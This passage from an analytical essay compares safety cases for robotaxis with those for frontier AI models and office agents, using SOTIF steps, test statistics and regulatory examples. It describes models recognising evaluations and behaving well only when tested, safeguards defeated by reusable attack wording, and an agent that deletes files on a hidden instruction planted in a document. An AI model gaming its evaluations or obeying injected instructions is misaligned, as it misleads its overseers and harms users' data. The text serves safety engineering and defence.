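The pace of change is another difficulty. ISO took seven years to revise ISO 26262, while the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for only one year of expected improvement from better prompting and added tools, plus some further training. Once a model improves by more than that, the developer needs a new case. If that happened once a year, about six cases would expire between UL 4600 and California's rules.

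Waymo also changes its software often, but the updated software still does the same task, driving a car. A new general-purpose model may do something that no earlier test covered. McDermid and colleagues think that traditional safety analysis, which is largely manual, cannot keep up, and they suggest automating parts of it, perhaps with general-purpose AI.

### Differences that make the evidence less informative

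Waymo's injury rate implies about 180 crashes with a reported injury in 271 million miles. That is enough data to compare the fleet with human drivers and to notice if a new version is much worse. No comparable record exists for an event that kills 1,000 people. Under the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

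The developer of a frontier model therefore has to watch for smaller events that precede a disaster. Google DeepMind's planned safety case was meant to keep incidents below a set number. This seemed odd to McDermid and colleagues because even one incident of the most severe kind would be too many. They suggested counting an incident each time a safeguard has to act. This would be similar to counting the robotaxi's late detections.

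But the count supports a claim about disasters only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a harmful request must get past three filters that each miss 1 in 100. If they fail independently, one request in a million gets through. If all three use the same underlying model, a request that gets past one may get past all three, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. McDermid and colleagues raise the same concern about using one AI system to justify confidence in another, unless the two have different training data.

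Attackers make the rates even less useful. An attacker whose first method fails will try another, whereas a road hazard such as fog does not change in response to what a car can handle. Suppose only one ordinary request in 10 million happens to contain wording that defeats a model's safeguards. A developer might reasonably ignore that rate for innocent users, but anyone who discovers the wording can use it in every request and post it online.

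Driving is also subject to deliberate abuse. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what prevents it once a vehicle has no human driver. But a person who steps in front of a robotaxi usually affects one car, while a published attack on a model can work for anyone with access to that model.

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a frontier model may also learn to recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, without anyone intending it. McDermid and colleagues worry about a model that learns to game its evaluation. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

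Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the model misbehaves in none of them. If the model behaves the same way in use, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.1% of cases. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 1%. If it recognised all of them, the tests are no evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking. More tests of the same kind would not help, so the safety case needs other evidence, such as records from real use or studies of the model's internal workings.

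### Weaker legal levers

California could take away Cruise's permits and bar Waymo from freeways. The White House accord gives no official comparable power over a frontier model. A safety case is less likely to stop a risky release when no permit depends on it, but it is also more necessary, because it may be the only place where the company commits to a specific claim.

Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, made a similar argument to the American government. It said that without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, accountability practices could have a meaningful effect only by assessing claims that developers had already specified. On that view, an outside assessor could catch OpenAI breaking a stated promise but could do little about a promise that was too weak.

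Existing regulators could cover part of the gap. McDermid and colleagues give the example of coastguard agencies, which could oversee AI that plans a ship's voyage but lack both the legal power and the capacity to consider risks beyond shipping. They suggest that national AI regulators handle direct uses of general models, such as attempts to influence an election, and advise the specialist agencies.

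*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more pessimistic about broad regulation. It considers a general-purpose regime unlikely at present, because AI has a vast range of uses and because its capabilities spread quickly to small developers that the state can hardly see. Its proposal covers only frontier AI and explicitly excludes self-driving cars. These obstacles are a reason to doubt that AI rules can copy a driving permit, though they would be less of a problem for a licence limited to the few companies that train the largest models.

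### A SOTIF analysis for a general-purpose agent

McDermid and colleagues see an obvious analogy between SOTIF and the argument that a model is safe because it behaves as intended. To show how far the analogy goes, the table applies the main steps of ISO 21448 to the robotaxi and to an invented example of an agent, meaning a model that can use software tools. The agent works on an office computer, where it can read and delete files, run commands, browse the web and send messages.

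| Step | Robotaxi | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function | Carry passengers around a city at up to 70 km/h | Carry out whatever computer task the user requests |
| Identify a hazard | The car does not slow for a person in its lane | The agent deletes files the user needs |
| Find the weaknesses | No requirement for people away from crossings, and few night images of people with bicycles | No rule about which files it may delete, and a tendency to mistake backups for duplicates |
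| Find the triggering condition | A woman pushes a bicycle across a dark road | The user says "free up some space", and the backup is the only copy |
| Estimate how often it arises | One night trip in 1,000 | One session in 1,000 |
| Change the function | Slow for any object moving towards the lane | Keep every deleted file for 30 days |
| Test known scenarios | Dummy and bicycle on a track | 3,000 clean-up requests on copied file systems |
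| Bound the unknown scenarios | Count new hazards per million km | The analysis breaks here |

The analysis works well up to the last row, and it leads to a good remedy. Keeping every deleted file for 30 days protects the backup whether or not the agent recognises it, just as slowing for every object protects a pedestrian the network mislabels.

The SOTIF vocabulary also helps engineers intervene early enough. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses "trigger" for the unsafe action, such as a command that erases a disk. The SOTIF triggering condition comes earlier and is closer to what *SafeAgent* calls the risk scenario, which is the user's instruction together with what the agent has already done. An engineer who starts from the vague instruction that led to the erase command would look for every way the agent could delete the same files, including ways that blocking the command alone might not prevent.

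The developer then has to argue that undiscovered hazards are rare enough. Suppose engineers find 20 new hazards in the first million sessions and five in the second million. For the robotaxi, similar figures supported an estimate of one new hazard every 200,000 km, because the next million kilometres would involve roughly the same kind of driving. But suppose users now connect the agent to their bank accounts. The earlier sessions included no payments, so the rate of one new hazard per 200,000 sessions is almost no help in estimating how often the agent will send money to the wrong person.

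The comparison fails because a SOTIF analysis needs a specified function (first row), and "whatever the user requests" specifies almost nothing. McDermid and colleagues make a related point about hazard analysis, which looks for deviations from what a system should do. They argue that this works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough to define the intended behavior, and that how to apply it to general-purpose AI needs more research.

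This failure arises because the office agent has no fixed task. An unlimited domain alone would not cause it. ISO 21448 formally covers cars at automation level 5, which have no restriction on where they drive, but their task is still only driving.

The analysis fails earlier when there is an attacker. If somebody sends the user a document containing a hidden instruction to delete the backup, and the agent obeys it, the estimate of one session in 1,000 does not apply because it came from innocent users. ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so the developer would need a security analysis of the same weakness.

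Generating more scenarios helps only partly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses a language model to produce 100 candidate scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, or 1,600 before filtering, and includes pressure from attackers in their design. For automated driving, ISO/PAS 8800 similarly requires synthetic edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). Generating scenarios can reveal surprises within the 16 kinds of risk, but it cannot show that no other kinds exist.

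A more promising fix is to give the agent a defined domain. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) argues that researchers should set an agent's scope before they measure how well it generalises. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds a fallback to a minimal risk condition if the system leaves its certified domain. The domain includes what the system is permitted to do as well as what it can do. For example, a robot able to cross a crowded hospital corridor may be barred from it at certain hours. But if an agent may attempt any task, no task is outside its domain, so the fallback would never start.

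*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed set of tasks and only the tools they need. For example, an airline could build an agent that only handles refunds. It could list the kinds of request, cap the amount of each refund, pass unusual cases to an employee and count new hazards per million refunds. Nearly all of the SOTIF analysis would then apply, although the airline would still need a separate defence against fraud.

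The airline, rather than the model's developer, would have to write most of that safety case. It would still need to know how the underlying model tends to fail, and McDermid and colleagues want developers to provide this information in a form that engineers can use to analyse a particular product. They also sketch a safety case with one module for the general model, which the developer can supply, and another for the system built on it, where the airline has to show that the refund agent is safe.
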